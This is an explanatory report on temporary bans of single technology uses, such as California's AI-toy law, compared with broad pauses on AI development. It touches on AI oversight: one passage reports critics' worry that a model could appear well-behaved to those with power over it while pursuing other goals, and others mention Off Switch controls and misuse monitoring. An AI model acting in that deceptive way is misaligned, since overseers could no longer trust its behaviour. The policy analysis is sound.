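# Use-specific moratoria: holding back one use of a technology until the safety research is done

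## What a use-specific moratorium is and how to judge one

A use-specific moratorium is a temporary ban on one application of a technology. Other applications stay legal, and so does most research on the technology. For example, a city might forbid its police to run face searches on video footage but still let people unlock their phones with similar software. One common argument for such bans is that they allow time for safety research before deployment, while giving up fewer of the technology's benefits than a complete ban would.

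That argument depends on someone doing the research that would make a dangerous use safe while a government or company holds that use back. A ban doesn't itself provide the money or staff for experiments, and it may even hinder them.

A recent Californian law shows the difficulty. On 10 September 2026 the governor signed SB 867, which forbids making or selling toys that contain a companion chatbot, an AI program that talks in a humanlike way and can keep up a relationship over many conversations, until 1 January 2031. Two weeks before the signing, Hinduja (2026) argued in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* that the ban would leave researchers in 2031 knowing about as little as they do now. Useful work had already gone ahead without a ban. Testers at the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, had found that a teddy bear called Kumma would explain where to find knives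 and how to light a match. The maker withdrew it, ran a safety audit and had a corrected version back on sale within weeks. Researchers at the University of Cambridge had watched 14 young children play with a leading AI toy. Hinduja added that laboratory sessions can't show how a year of ordinary use affects a growing child, and that the toys have to be in homes for researchers to learn this.

The point about long-term effects is the stronger part of this argument. Testers can find faults like Kumma's in an afternoon with a toy from another state, but they can't observe a year of bedtime conversations with a toy that no family owns. However, SB 867 applies only in California, so researchers could still collect that evidence from families elsewhere.

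### Four kinds of hold

*Hold* here means any temporary stop, whether it comes from a law, a contract, a funding condition or a voluntary promise. In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, Herzog and Parson (2016) compared twelve historical cases, from whaling to human cloning. They placed the moratorium between consent and prohibition, and noted that it may end in a permanent ban, free resumption or resumption under limits. Some stops called moratoria are not really provisional. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission, noted that the word sometimes means "a ban I don't want to call a ban".

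A *use-specific hold* stops one application of a technology. SB 867, for example, makes a chatbot illegal in a toy bear but not on a tablet. A *research hold* stops a class of experiments, whatever their purpose, as when biologists agreed in 1974 to hold off on certain kinds of gene splicing. A *funding pause* withdraws one funder's money but leaves the work legal for anyone who can pay for it another way. Through the 1980s the US government would not fund research on in vitro fertilisation, but private clinics continued it, partly with patients' fees. A *broad pause* stops development of the technology itself beyond some level, whatever its use. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause on training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4.

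Broad pauses can have exceptions, which makes them harder to distinguish from use-specific moratoria. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a long halt to advanced AI, during which narrow systems for biology and medicine could continue. The halt could end once humanity had justified confidence that further development would not cause catastrophe. The practical difference is that a use nobody thought about in advance must wait for permission under a broad pause but can go ahead under a use-specific moratorium.

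Past cases are a mix of these kinds. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments that join DNA from different organisms. In October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful in mammals. Britain kept genetically modified crops out of commercial fields around the turn of the century while field trials measured their effects on farmland wildlife. In June 2020 Amazon barred the police from using its face recognition software for a year, according to DW's *Amazon bans police use of facial recognition tech* (2020). Several governments have made energy projects wait for missing evidence. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of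 War*, Amodei (2026) refused on behalf of the AI company Anthropic to supply the US military with models for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without a human decision.

The recombinant DNA and gain-of-function holds stopped experiments, while the facial recognition holds stopped a use. Even a very successful hold on experiments is weaker evidence for a deployment ban than it looks, because the people it stops can do safety work themselves and want their experiments back. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts how about 150 molecular biologists met in California only months after the 1974 letter and agreed on how to resume. A police force that loses a face-search tool has no laboratory, and the company that made the tool has other customers to serve. But a hold on experiments can also stop the work that would reveal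 the size of the risk, whereas a hold on a use leaves laboratories open and prevents only what people could have learned from real users.

### The parts of a hold

Herzog and Parson describe a moratorium by its scope, who adopts it, whom it binds, and the conditions for ending it. For the research, it also matters whether the moratorium permits tests during the hold and what happens if time runs out.

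*Scope* is what the hold covers. The Californian law, as given on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 867* (2026), covers physical products for play by children under 16. It excludes voice-controlled speakers that form no lasting relationship with the user, and video-game characters that talk only about the game. It also doesn't cover chatbot apps on phones and tablets, and Hinduja objects that these account for most of the exposure: in a national survey, three in five American teenagers had used a conversational chatbot, and nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience. A hold has *leakage* when the held activity carries on elsewhere, under another name or through another supplier.

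The boundary is harder to draw where the dangerous activity and the informative one differ only in size, as in climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the global climate. A small test release of reflective particles and a full deployment lie on one continuum, and it isn't obvious whether to divide it by area, duration or amount of material. Parson and the physicist David Keith once proposed imposing a moratorium above a high threshold and allowing research below a much lower one, leaving the gap between them for later. Herzog and Parson treat this as one attempt and don't claim that it solves the problem.

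*Who the hold binds* depends largely on who adopts it. In arms control, according to RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies, a moratorium is a state's voluntary suspension of some military activity, with political but no legal force. A group that binds itself often has only persuasion to enforce the promise, while a legislature can impose penalties. A funder binds only its grantees. After the government declined to fund fertility research, Cook-Deegan writes, the work moved to private centres, where officials could no longer monitor it. In 1988 the congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the work.

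The *release condition* is the finding, rule or event that should end the hold. Berg and colleagues asked for restraint until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or had adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The U.S. Government tied its funding pause to the adoption of a new policy. SB 867 sets only an end date. Holds tied to a policy or a date can end before the research is finished. Requiring a finding creates the most pressure to do the research, but the finding may never come, and the temporary hold would then be permanent in practice.

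A *research exemption* allows the tests that the release condition calls for to go ahead during the hold. SRM360, an information site on reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, lists climate-engineering moratoria or proposals from the Convention on Biological Diversity in 2010, the Climate Overshoot Commission in 2023 and the European Commission's scientific advisers in 2024, all of which allow small outdoor experiments. How much an exemption can achieve depends on the risk. Herzog and Parson point out that the main worry with recombinant DNA and dangerous viruses was an escape from the laboratory, and researchers could study containment without continuing the risky experiments. Small climate experiments only partly reveal what a large intervention would do. AI toys seem closer to the climate case, since the open question is about months of use by many children. SB 867 has no research exemption.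 It forbids manufacture as well as sale, so on a plain reading, a Californian laboratory that built a talking bear for a study with children would break the law.

The *default at expiry* is whether the use begins or the ban continues if the term ends before anyone has met the release condition. Under SB 867, sales become legal again in 2031, whatever the state of the evidence. By contrast, the ACLU of Washington (2021) reported that Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely.

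A default can also take hold without anyone choosing it. US rules barred federal money for in vitro fertilisation research unless an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it. According to Cook-Deegan, the board operated from 1977 to 1980, found some of the research acceptable and recommended changes to the rules, but the responsible cabinet secretary never accepted them. Then the board's budget went to a new presidential commission and the board ceased to exist. The rules still required its approval, so the hold continued because no one had the power to lift it.

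### Five questions to ask of any hold

There is no established scale for grading a moratorium by the research it brings about. Herzog and Parson found strikingly little scholarly literature on moratoria, and no earlier study that drew on more than two cases. The questions below are this report's own way of comparing very different moratoria and have no wider authority.

1. Did anyone name the missing research?
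2. Did someone have the job of doing it, and the money?
3. Did the hold permit the necessary tests?
4. Did results arrive while the hold stood?
5. Did those results decide how it ended?

The questions follow the order in which things can go wrong. If nobody has connected a hold to a particular unknown, funders have no research to pay for. Even a well-funded programme fails if its central experiment is illegal. The last question is the most demanding, because officials can cite a study in a decision they would have made anyway. A fair test is whether the hold would have ended differently if the study had found the opposite. The moratorium on commercial whaling fails this test. The whaling commission's scientific committee repeatedly reported that hunters could take some species without risking extinction, and opponents of whaling turned to criticising the committee's methods or doubting that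 anyone could enforce the catch limits.

SB 867 does badly from the start. It lists no open questions, assigns no agency to answer them, and appropriates no money. Testing is still partly possible, because researchers can examine toys from outside California. It is too early to look for results, but the ban ends on a fixed date, so no finding can change its length unless the legislature passes another law.

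Even if a hold does well on all five questions, the research might have happened anyway. A hold's *research yield* is only the safety research that would not have happened, or not as soon, without it. This is hard to measure because holds and research budgets often have a common cause. A frightening accident or a newspaper story alarms the public, and that alarm leads to both the ban and the grant. Counting the studies that appear during a hold will then overstate its effect. Better evidence would be a funder who paid because of the hold, or a question that went unstudied in places where the use stayed legal. The Kumma tests and the Cambridge play sessions both happened with no moratorium in force, which is evidence against any large claim about the research yield of toy bans. They are much weaker evidence about long-term studies, which cost more and which no toy maker has an obvious reason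 to fund.

### Three purposes

People adopt moratoria to gain knowledge, to give lawmakers time, or to express a moral refusal. The yardstick applies only to the first purpose, which is also the only one that safety research can fulfill.

SB 867 looks less like a failure given its sponsor's aim. The Office of Senator Padilla presented the four-year pause as time to modernise the law and get protections for children right. Good studies would help, but a legislature could write decent rules from what testers already know, or pass nothing despite having excellent studies. Amazon likewise said it hoped its one-year pause would give Congress time to act. The test of a moratorium with this aim is whether a law exists when it ends.

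Moral refusals are different again, as Anthropic's two exclusions in the same dispute show. Amodei defended the exclusion of autonomous weapons mainly by saying that current systems are too unreliable, and he offered to work with the military on improving them. But he called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. Better engineering could at least partly answer the objection to weapons but not the one to surveillance, which more accurate tracking might well strengthen.

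Herzog and Parson also sort moratoria by purpose, but they draw the categories differently. Their "risk-management" type covers both assessing a danger and writing rules for it. This report separates the two because either can be finished without the other. Their "principled-conflict" type is close to moral refusal. In their "bargaining" type, states suspend a tempting act, such as a nuclear test, so that negotiations can continue. This type is closest to gaining time for law.

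In practice, holds often mix purposes. Opponents who think an activity is wrong in itself can seldom win an outright ban, so they settle for a temporary one that people worried about risk will also support. The coalition then sets up a risk assessment that cannot change the minds of those who object on principle. Herzog and Parson see this in human cloning, where the main objections were largely ethical and legal but the expert panel based its advice mostly on health risks to the cloned person. If those risks shrink, the hold loses its official justification even though the original objections remain.

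Inquiry can sometimes move a moral dispute forward. In 1974 Congress suspended research on living fetuses before or after abortion until a national commission had reported. Cook-Deegan describes how the commissioners began to search for common ground once they looked at actual projects. They agreed that researchers must treat a fetus intended for abortion no differently from one intended for birth, and must either aim to benefit it or expose it to no more than minimal risk. Most of the research could continue on those terms. The commissioners reached them by arguing over cases, and no laboratory result could have supplied the principle of equal treatment.

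## When waiting for research is worth its cost

The case for holding back a use until researchers know how to make it safe rests on five premises:

1. Lawmakers can separate the hazardous use from the technology's other uses.
2. Researchers can get the missing knowledge without full deployment.
3. The hold makes that knowledge likelier, or brings it sooner.
4. Leakage is small.
5. The hold ends on evidence.

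There are good reasons to doubt each of these. Even if all five are true, waiting means losing the good that a safe use would have done in the meantime. In the 1970s, economists working on nature conservation worked out how to weigh that loss against the value of knowing more.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner deciding on a development that nobody can later undo, such as clearing a forest for farmland. If the planner clears the forest today, anything botanists learn about it in the next ten years comes too late. If the planner waits, they can still clear it later, and they will know more by then. The French economist Claude Henry developed the same idea that year. Economists use the term *quasi-option value* for the extra value that waiting has because of what the planner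 may learn.

This value is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a project will gain *b* with probability *p* and otherwise lose *a*. A planner who must decide without knowing which will happen can expect *pb* − (1 − *p*)*a* on average from going ahead. A planner who will know before deciding can expect *pb*, going ahead only in the good case. The difference is (1 − *p*)*a*, the chance of a bad outcome multiplied by the loss. This formula applies when the planner would have gone ahead without the information. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) derives it from a two-period version of the original model.

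A planner who forgets that information may arrive will therefore be somewhat too keen to build now. But this doesn't mean the planner should always wait. Arrow and Fisher said that irreversibility only reduces the benefits of acting, which the planner must still weigh against the costs. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) describes this kind of precaution as paying a premium to keep things as they are while new information comes in, and that premium can be too high.

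Delay also gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty, according to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis. The chapter adds that waiting can itself do irreversible harm, as when governments put off action on climate change and the warming continues. A hold on a medical use of AI also does irreversible harm if patients die whom the AI would have saved.

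There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but ordinary questions, such as how to value benefits to other countries, mattered considerably more. In a hold on one use of a technology, poor estimates of the harm and the benefit can likewise easily outweigh any gain from waiting.

### A worked example

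In this example, which uses invented numbers, one use of a technology would run for ten years. If it is safe, it yields a benefit of 10 a year. There is a 30% chance that it is unsafe, in which case it yields nothing and causes a single, irreversible loss of 200. For simplicity, the example leaves out the cost of the research, and benefits count equally whichever year they arrive.

Deploying now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10 on average, so a government that cared only about the average would allow the use if it had no prospect of learning more.

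Suppose the government imposes a two-year hold, during which researchers find out for certain whether the use is safe. If it is, eight years of benefits remain. If it isn't, the government never allows it and nobody loses anything. The expected value of the hold is 0.7 × 80 = 56.

But if nobody does the research and the use begins anyway when the hold expires, the government has given up two years of benefits and still faces the whole risk. This hold is worth 56 − 60 = −4, which is worse than deploying at once. The difference of 60 between the two holds is the chance of danger multiplied by the loss, as in the formula above.

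The choice therefore depends on *q*, the chance of getting the research. The hold beats immediate deployment if 56*q* − 4(1 − *q*) is more than 10, so *q* must exceed 14/60, or about 23%. If failure to get the research leads to a continued ban instead, failure is worth 0, and *q* need only exceed 10/56, or about 18%.

These thresholds are low mainly because the assumed 30% chance of disaster is high. The table changes only that assumption.

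| Chance the use is unsafe | Value of deploying now | Value of a hold with conclusive research | Value of a hold without research, then deployment | Chance of research needed if the use begins at expiry | Chance of research needed if the ban continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 56 | −4 | 23% | 18% |
| 20% | 40 | 64 | 24 | 40% | 63% |
| 10% | 70 | 72 | 52 | 90% | 97% |

At a 10% chance of danger, the government should wait only if the research is nearly certain to give an answer. Below about 9%, a two-year hold isn't worthwhile even if the research is certain to succeed. If the chance is above one in three, deploying now is expected to do more harm than good, so the hold should be compared with an outright ban instead.

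The better default when the moratorium expires also depends on how likely the use is to be safe. When it is probably safe, letting it start automatically is better, because a continued ban would forgo large benefits if the research never came. When the chance that it is safe is 30%, continuing the ban is slightly better.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the order of inventions

In the example, the government can say no after two years. Real governments often find this hard, because by then people have come to rely on the technology. The British writer David Collingridge made this problem famous in a 1980 book on the social control of technology. He wrote that early on, when a technology is easy to control, people don't know enough about its harms to justify controlling it, yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge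 and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

A hold is meant to prolong the early period, when a technology is still easy to refuse, but it addresses only half of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the effects of a new technology become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build social and economic life around it. If that is the only way to learn about them, a hold keeps the technology controllable but also leaves its effects unknown.

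Collingridge's own remedies were different. Genus and Stirling list several, including keeping options open, making technologies less sensitive to mistakes and managing entrenchment, the process by which a technology becomes hard to remove. Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to correct. A city that took his advice might allow police face searches under a contract it could cancel within a month, and make sure detectives kept their older methods in working order. Where the harm is reversible, this is a real alternative to a hold, but it is much less attractive where one mistake costs 200.

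In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody can permanently stop the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but people can affect how fast different technologies advance, and so the order in which they arrive. He called for "differential technological development", which means slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

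One of Bostrom's examples is close to a use-specific hold. He imagined that a laboratory had built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects atom by atom, at a time when destructive self-copying machines were much easier to design than any defence against them. He thought the world would have to limit the uses of assemblers temporarily, with thorough monitoring, until there were reliable countermeasures, but wouldn't have to ban them. He was also prepared to see powerful states enforce these limits on unwilling ones, by military force as a last resort, though few use-specific holds could have enforcement that strong.

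In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a more general method for funders and regulators. They suggest delaying technologies that increase risk while advancing three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing its source, and substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger. The method works only if people can foresee a technology's impacts and change when it is developed. They find that both are sometimes possible, and they present the method as one approach among others, not a replacement for wider governance.

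Differential development gives a stronger reason for a hold than option value does, because safety researchers may be able to make a bad project good, while Arrow and Fisher's planner only finds out whether it is bad. If the research in the example always produced a fix for any danger it found, a successful hold would be worth the full 80 instead of 56, and the hold would need about a 17% chance of research instead of 23%.

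The research should come before the use, not alongside it, because safety measures often achieve little when engineers add them late and much of the project is already fixed. Sandberg, one of Sandbrink's co-authors, makes this point in a later chapter, *Differential Technology Development*, with the example of the code locks that the United States began fitting to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. The military resented the locks, fitted them slowly, and may have set the codes to a row of zeros.

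### Separating one use from the others

People are often bad at predicting what a technology will be used for, which counts against the first premise. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Sandberg recounts that officials told Ufimtsev his work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project. Military censors missed this use during the Cold War, so a city council will surely miss some uses too. Sandberg thinks judgement is least reliable for general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects, good and bad. Some people conclude that AI is too general for narrow limits to work at all.

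But lawmakers can adopt a use-specific hold without a complete forecast, as long as they can identify one use whose danger they can already see. Sandberg says this is easier when the risk comes from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. A weapon that chooses its own targets meets the first condition because the worrying feature is the purpose of the device, which isn't true of a general chatbot that someone misuses.

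Some economic theory also supports treating uses differently. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors that adopts a powerful new technology while learning about its risks. Gradual adoption was best. When firms ignored some of the damage they did to others, uniform rules across sectors helped but generally weren't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarises the policy that might do best as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors. This evidence is limited because the model takes the boundaries between sectors as given, while regulators have to find them, and firms will have reasons to describe a forbidden use as a permitted one.

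### Learning without full deployment

The economist Joshua Gans has made the most serious case against the second premise. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) shows that the argument for delay depends on how regulators learn. If they learn about harms only from real-world use, it is generally better to adopt AI faster, because regulators then discover the harms sooner and can react. The case for speed is stronger when adoption is reversible. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary from Economic Policy, the journal that published the paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without putting products on the market.

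Irreversibility does not always justify waiting, either. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier uses the release of genetically modified organisms as an example of a decision where new information comes only from making an irreversible commitment. The decision-maker then learns nothing by waiting, so the usual reason to wait can disappear.

Fisher and Hanemann had already answered a similar objection in 1985. They accepted that some learning depends on development, but asked whether development is the only way to get the information and how much of it is needed. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil under the sea off California. But to find out what a forest is worth as a source of medicines, biologists have to study the plants, and logging won't help. Fisher and Hanemann thought most disputes about environmental harm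 were more like the forest example. Where development is needed for learning, they added, the right policy depends on how much each further bit of development reveals.

Their question about quantity matters most for a hold, because it suggests a trial. Suppose, in the example, that only real use can show whether the technology is safe, but that a two-year trial at one-twentieth of full scale would always reveal the answer. If harm is proportional to scale, a trial of an unsafe technology causes a loss of 10 instead of 200, and the trial is worth about 54, nearly as much as conclusive laboratory research and far more than deploying at once. If even a small trial can cause the whole loss of 200, the trial is worth about −3.

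Gans is closer to this position than his main result might suggest. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) opposes pausing AI development but recommends more small experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage. A hold with a generous research exemption would allow those experiments. They cannot reveal the harm, however, if it appears only when millions of people use the technology together, as may be true of AI's effects on employment, or if the hold forbids the informative tests, as happened for a time with recombinant DNA.

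### Whether a hold brings research or drives it away

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the planner does. If researchers are already close to an answer, a hold can be worthwhile without causing any research, because it only has to keep the use from starting before the answer comes. The third premise matters when nobody is working on the problem. Fisher and Hanemann admitted that information usually costs money and arrives only if someone acts to get it.

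A hold can make conclusive research less likely in at least three ways. It removes the revenue that would have paid for the research and the users whose data would have shown what goes wrong. It also removes urgency, because officials who have banned something no longer have to worry about it this year. These losses can determine whether a hold is worthwhile. In the example, if the chance of conclusive research is 40%, a hold that lapses into deployment is worth 20, twice the value of deploying now. If the hold itself cuts that chance to 15%, it is worth only 5.

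There is some evidence that researchers are easier to deter than users. Sandberg observes that scientists usually work openly, in organisations that obey the law and want funding and prestige, while criminals have already accepted the risk of breaking the law. Bans on recreational drugs left production and use widespread but drastically reduced research into the drugs. Research on psychedelics has only recently begun to recover.

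Legal uncertainty alone may deter people from doing safety research. In an earlier version of his adoption paper, Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. This is only indirect evidence, because patents measure invention in general and not safety research. But a company that abandons a product will probably abandon its safety tests too.

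Embryonic stem cells are a more encouraging case. A 1996 US law barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, and later policy kept the federal role small. Privately funded scientists continued their work, and several states funded research to keep it from moving abroad. Withholding one source of funding may do little harm if other funders want the results enough to replace it.

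A hold can raise the chance of research mainly by making release depend on the result. A company that can sell its product today has little to gain from a study that might find problems with it. If it can't sell the product until the study is finished, every month of delay costs it money. Fisher and Hanemann noticed a weaker version of this effect, in which merely proposing to develop a piece of land may arouse public interest and start a research programme on what is there.

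A company's incentive to do the research depends heavily on what happens when the moratorium's term ends. If sales begin automatically after two years, a study can only hurt the company. If the ban continues, the company must produce evidence or lose the market. This makes the research more likely, but it also gives the company a strong reason to produce *favourable* evidence. The people who know most about a product are often keener than the regulator to develop it, and they may not report everything they know. Having someone other than the company choose the tester can reduce this problem, even if the company pays for the tests.

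According to Sandberg, researchers often learn a great deal from the first studies of a new subject, but later studies must be larger and larger to add anything. If nobody has studied the question before, a modest grant attached to a moratorium could therefore considerably raise the chance of an answer.

The obvious alternative to a moratorium is to make companies pay for harm afterwards. In work on regulating the direction of innovation, Gans finds that this liability does better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. It leaves firms with both revenue and a reason to investigate. But liability deters a firm much less when the possible loss is greater than everything the firm owns, and the fall in implant patents suggests that it can also deter useful work.

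### Leakage

Sandberg reviews attempts to ban or restrict technologies, from margarine to nuclear weapons, and concludes that none has been completely effective. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and secretly, when they badly want it, and when many parties are involved. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, but code was too easy to copy and the internet was too international.

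Having many independent developers makes this worse, even if all of them mean well. When any one party can act alone, the party with the most mistaken judgement decides for everyone, which Sandberg calls the unilateralist's curse. If twenty companies judged independently and each had a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous use was safe, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would go ahead.

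The importance of full enforcement depends on the kind of harm. Bostrom pointed out that imperfect enforcement may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, while a single breach could be fatal with machines that copy themselves in the wild. In the worked example, suppose that a third of the use moves abroad and takes a third of the benefits and risk with it. The hold then achieves less, but the comparison for the remaining two-thirds is unchanged, so the probability required of the research is still only 23%. But if one user anywhere can cause the whole loss, the hold gives up the benefits at home and prevents almost none of the risk.

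Use-specific holds have some of the features that make bans more likely to work, according to Sandberg's review: the use is obvious, few people want it, or there is a single point of decision and enforcement. A government that restrains its own police or army has such a point, at least on paper. Enforcers can sometimes create one, as a 2006 US law did when it left online gambling itself legal but stopped American banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Some gamblers got around the law, but it prevented the growth of a market aimed at Americans. States also banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. Interest in them seems to have stayed low, although weapons that dazzle may partly evade the ban.

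Leakage can even help the research. For example, researchers can study AI toys in states that still allow them, but that evidence comes from exposing children in those states to the risk.

### Ending on evidence

Sceptics can fairly say, citing whaling, that politics usually decides when a hold ends. Safety evidence is also seldom conclusive, so opponents and supporters can always disagree about whether a longer study is needed.

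Officials can limit this by writing down, before the results exist, which finding would end the hold, who will judge it and what happens if no one produces it. They can still ignore the rule later, but they have to do so publicly. Such a rule is much easier to agree on when the question is how often a system makes a certain error than when people disagree about whether even a perfect system would be acceptable.

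Imperfect research can still justify waiting. Suppose the research in the example always clears a safe use but wrongly clears half of the unsafe ones. A hold that gets this research is worth 56 − 30 = 26, compared with 10 for deploying now. But if the use begins anyway when the hold expires, the research must be at least 47% likely to arrive to justify the hold, about twice the original figure.

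## Narrow exclusions compared with a broad pause on AI

Pausing one use of a technology makes sense when most of the danger comes from how people use it. Supporters of a broad pause on AI think much of the danger comes from the models themselves, regardless of who runs them or why, and that any list of forbidden uses will therefore leave out something important.

### From the 2023 letter to the proposals of 2026

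In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the pause never happened. Governments did react, though none of the measures that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lists stopped anyone from training a larger model. These were a US executive order in October 2023 that made developers share safety-test results with the federal government, a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed in Britain the next month, and a series of new public institutes for AI safety.

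Even people who wanted to slow AI down had little enthusiasm for the pause the letter requested. In September 2023, a group of forecasters and activists who all considered AI dangerous debated pauses in a series of essays. The organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, according to *Pause For Thought*, blogger Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might not have delayed anything.

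Later proposals set a condition for lifting the restriction instead of an end date. In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost everything of economic value. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it. In a poll the institute published that month, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be built until it was demonstrably safe.

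Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, had set out a longer plan that May in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Governments would first build an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor frontier AI work and stop it on demand. They would later use it to impose the worldwide Halt, which would still allow safe narrow systems. Barnett and Scher think the research needed to end the Halt could take decades. In their own judgement, the risk of losing control of AI is low under this plan and high if private companies continue under light regulation. They admit that a Halt would be hard to achieve and would delay AI's benefits.

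### Where the two differ

The table compares a hold on one use with a pause on training any model above some limit.

| | Use-specific hold | Broad pause |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards it reaches | Harm from the named use | Harm from any model above the limit, including uses nobody foresaw |
| Research it leaves possible | Nearly all, including work on the strongest models | Work on models below the limit |
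| Cost | The benefits of one use | The benefits of every stronger model |
| What inspectors must watch | What customers do | Large stocks of advanced chips |
| Leakage | Another supplier takes the order | Another country takes the lead |
| What would end it | Evidence about one use | Evidence that models nobody has built would be safe |

A broad pause is easier to verify than a narrow exclusion, at least for now. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which governments can count and whose export they can restrict. A forbidden question to an existing model leaves no such trace, but the developer can often see it if the model runs on the developer's own servers. For example, Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it would keep all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days to look for misuse. Developers can't monitor use this way once they publish a model's weights,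 the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can then run the model in private.

A broad pause will also become harder to verify as training methods and chips improve. Alexander expects that people will eventually be able to train powerful AI on a laptop. Governments would then have to restrict ordinary computers or abandon the pause. When he entered drastic limits on computing power into an online forecasting tool, its date for transformative AI moved from 2040 to 2070 at the latest.

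Someone who takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously can still think that a long pause would do too much harm. Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. But he thinks that if nobody ever builds advanced AI, there is a more than 50% chance that within a century an engineered pandemic kills most people or society declines severely. He therefore favours short, carefully timed pauses. Both numbers are guesses, and a reader who doubled the first and halved the second would reach a different conclusion.

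### Whether safety research needs the strongest models

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in the 2023 debate that a pause would damage the alignment research its supporters wanted to make time for. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and Belrose thought they needed advanced models to experiment on. Before such models existed, she said, they theorised without testing their ideas, and some of their mistakes still confuse the field. She gave Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as one example. Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom had got some things right and had described something like the direction alignment research later took.

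Work in 2026 supports Belrose's general point. To test whether its safeguards against hacking would hold, Anthropic had to let people attack a model that was good at hacking. But the objection depends on how capable models are when the pause begins. A pause in 2023 would have confined researchers to models about as strong as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. A pause now would leave them with models that can break into real computer systems, and they could probably study those models for years before running out of important questions.

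Supporters of a long pause also think there will be little time to do the research later. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Rob Bensinger argues that the field is radically unprepared for smarter-than-human AI and will have very little time to work out how to make it safe once it exists. This is a strong reason to start the research early, but it supports a pause only if researchers can make progress on systems weaker than the ones that worry them.

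Belrose was more optimistic about alignment to begin with. She pointed to companies' success in training language models to behave well, for example to refuse to say racist things. Several critics answered that a model might say nice things to the people with power over it while having other goals. David Manheim, who argued for a pause enforced by a new regulator, thought after the debate that most of the disagreement was about predictions like these and little of it was about values. He wrote that optimists about alignment oppose pausing, while most pessimists are open to evidence that a specific system is safe.

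A use-specific hold leaves all of this research legal, but it gives companies a reason to fund only the research relevant to the banned use. A toy maker banned from selling its talking bear has a commercial interest in making a chatbot safe for children, but not in how a much more capable model behaves when unobserved. A broad pause gives every frontier developer a stake in solving the general problem. Developers could also afford the work because they could keep selling their existing models.

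### Catch-up growth and the end of a pause

A pause on training doesn't stop chips from improving. When it ends, companies can use several years of hardware improvements at once, and AI might advance in one large jump. Participants in the debate called this a *compute overhang*. For example, if the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, developers could afford training runs four times as large after a five-year pause. Gradual progress seems safer, because researchers can find the faults in one system before a much stronger one arrives.

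Governments could reduce the jump by raising the limit slowly, or by restricting chip production too. Belrose doubted that they would manage to raise the limit slowly, because she expected political pressure to lift the pause quickly to grow as countries outside the agreement caught up. A use-specific hold largely avoids the jump because training continues throughout, although a company that has prepared for the end of a hold may still release a product to millions of people on the first day.

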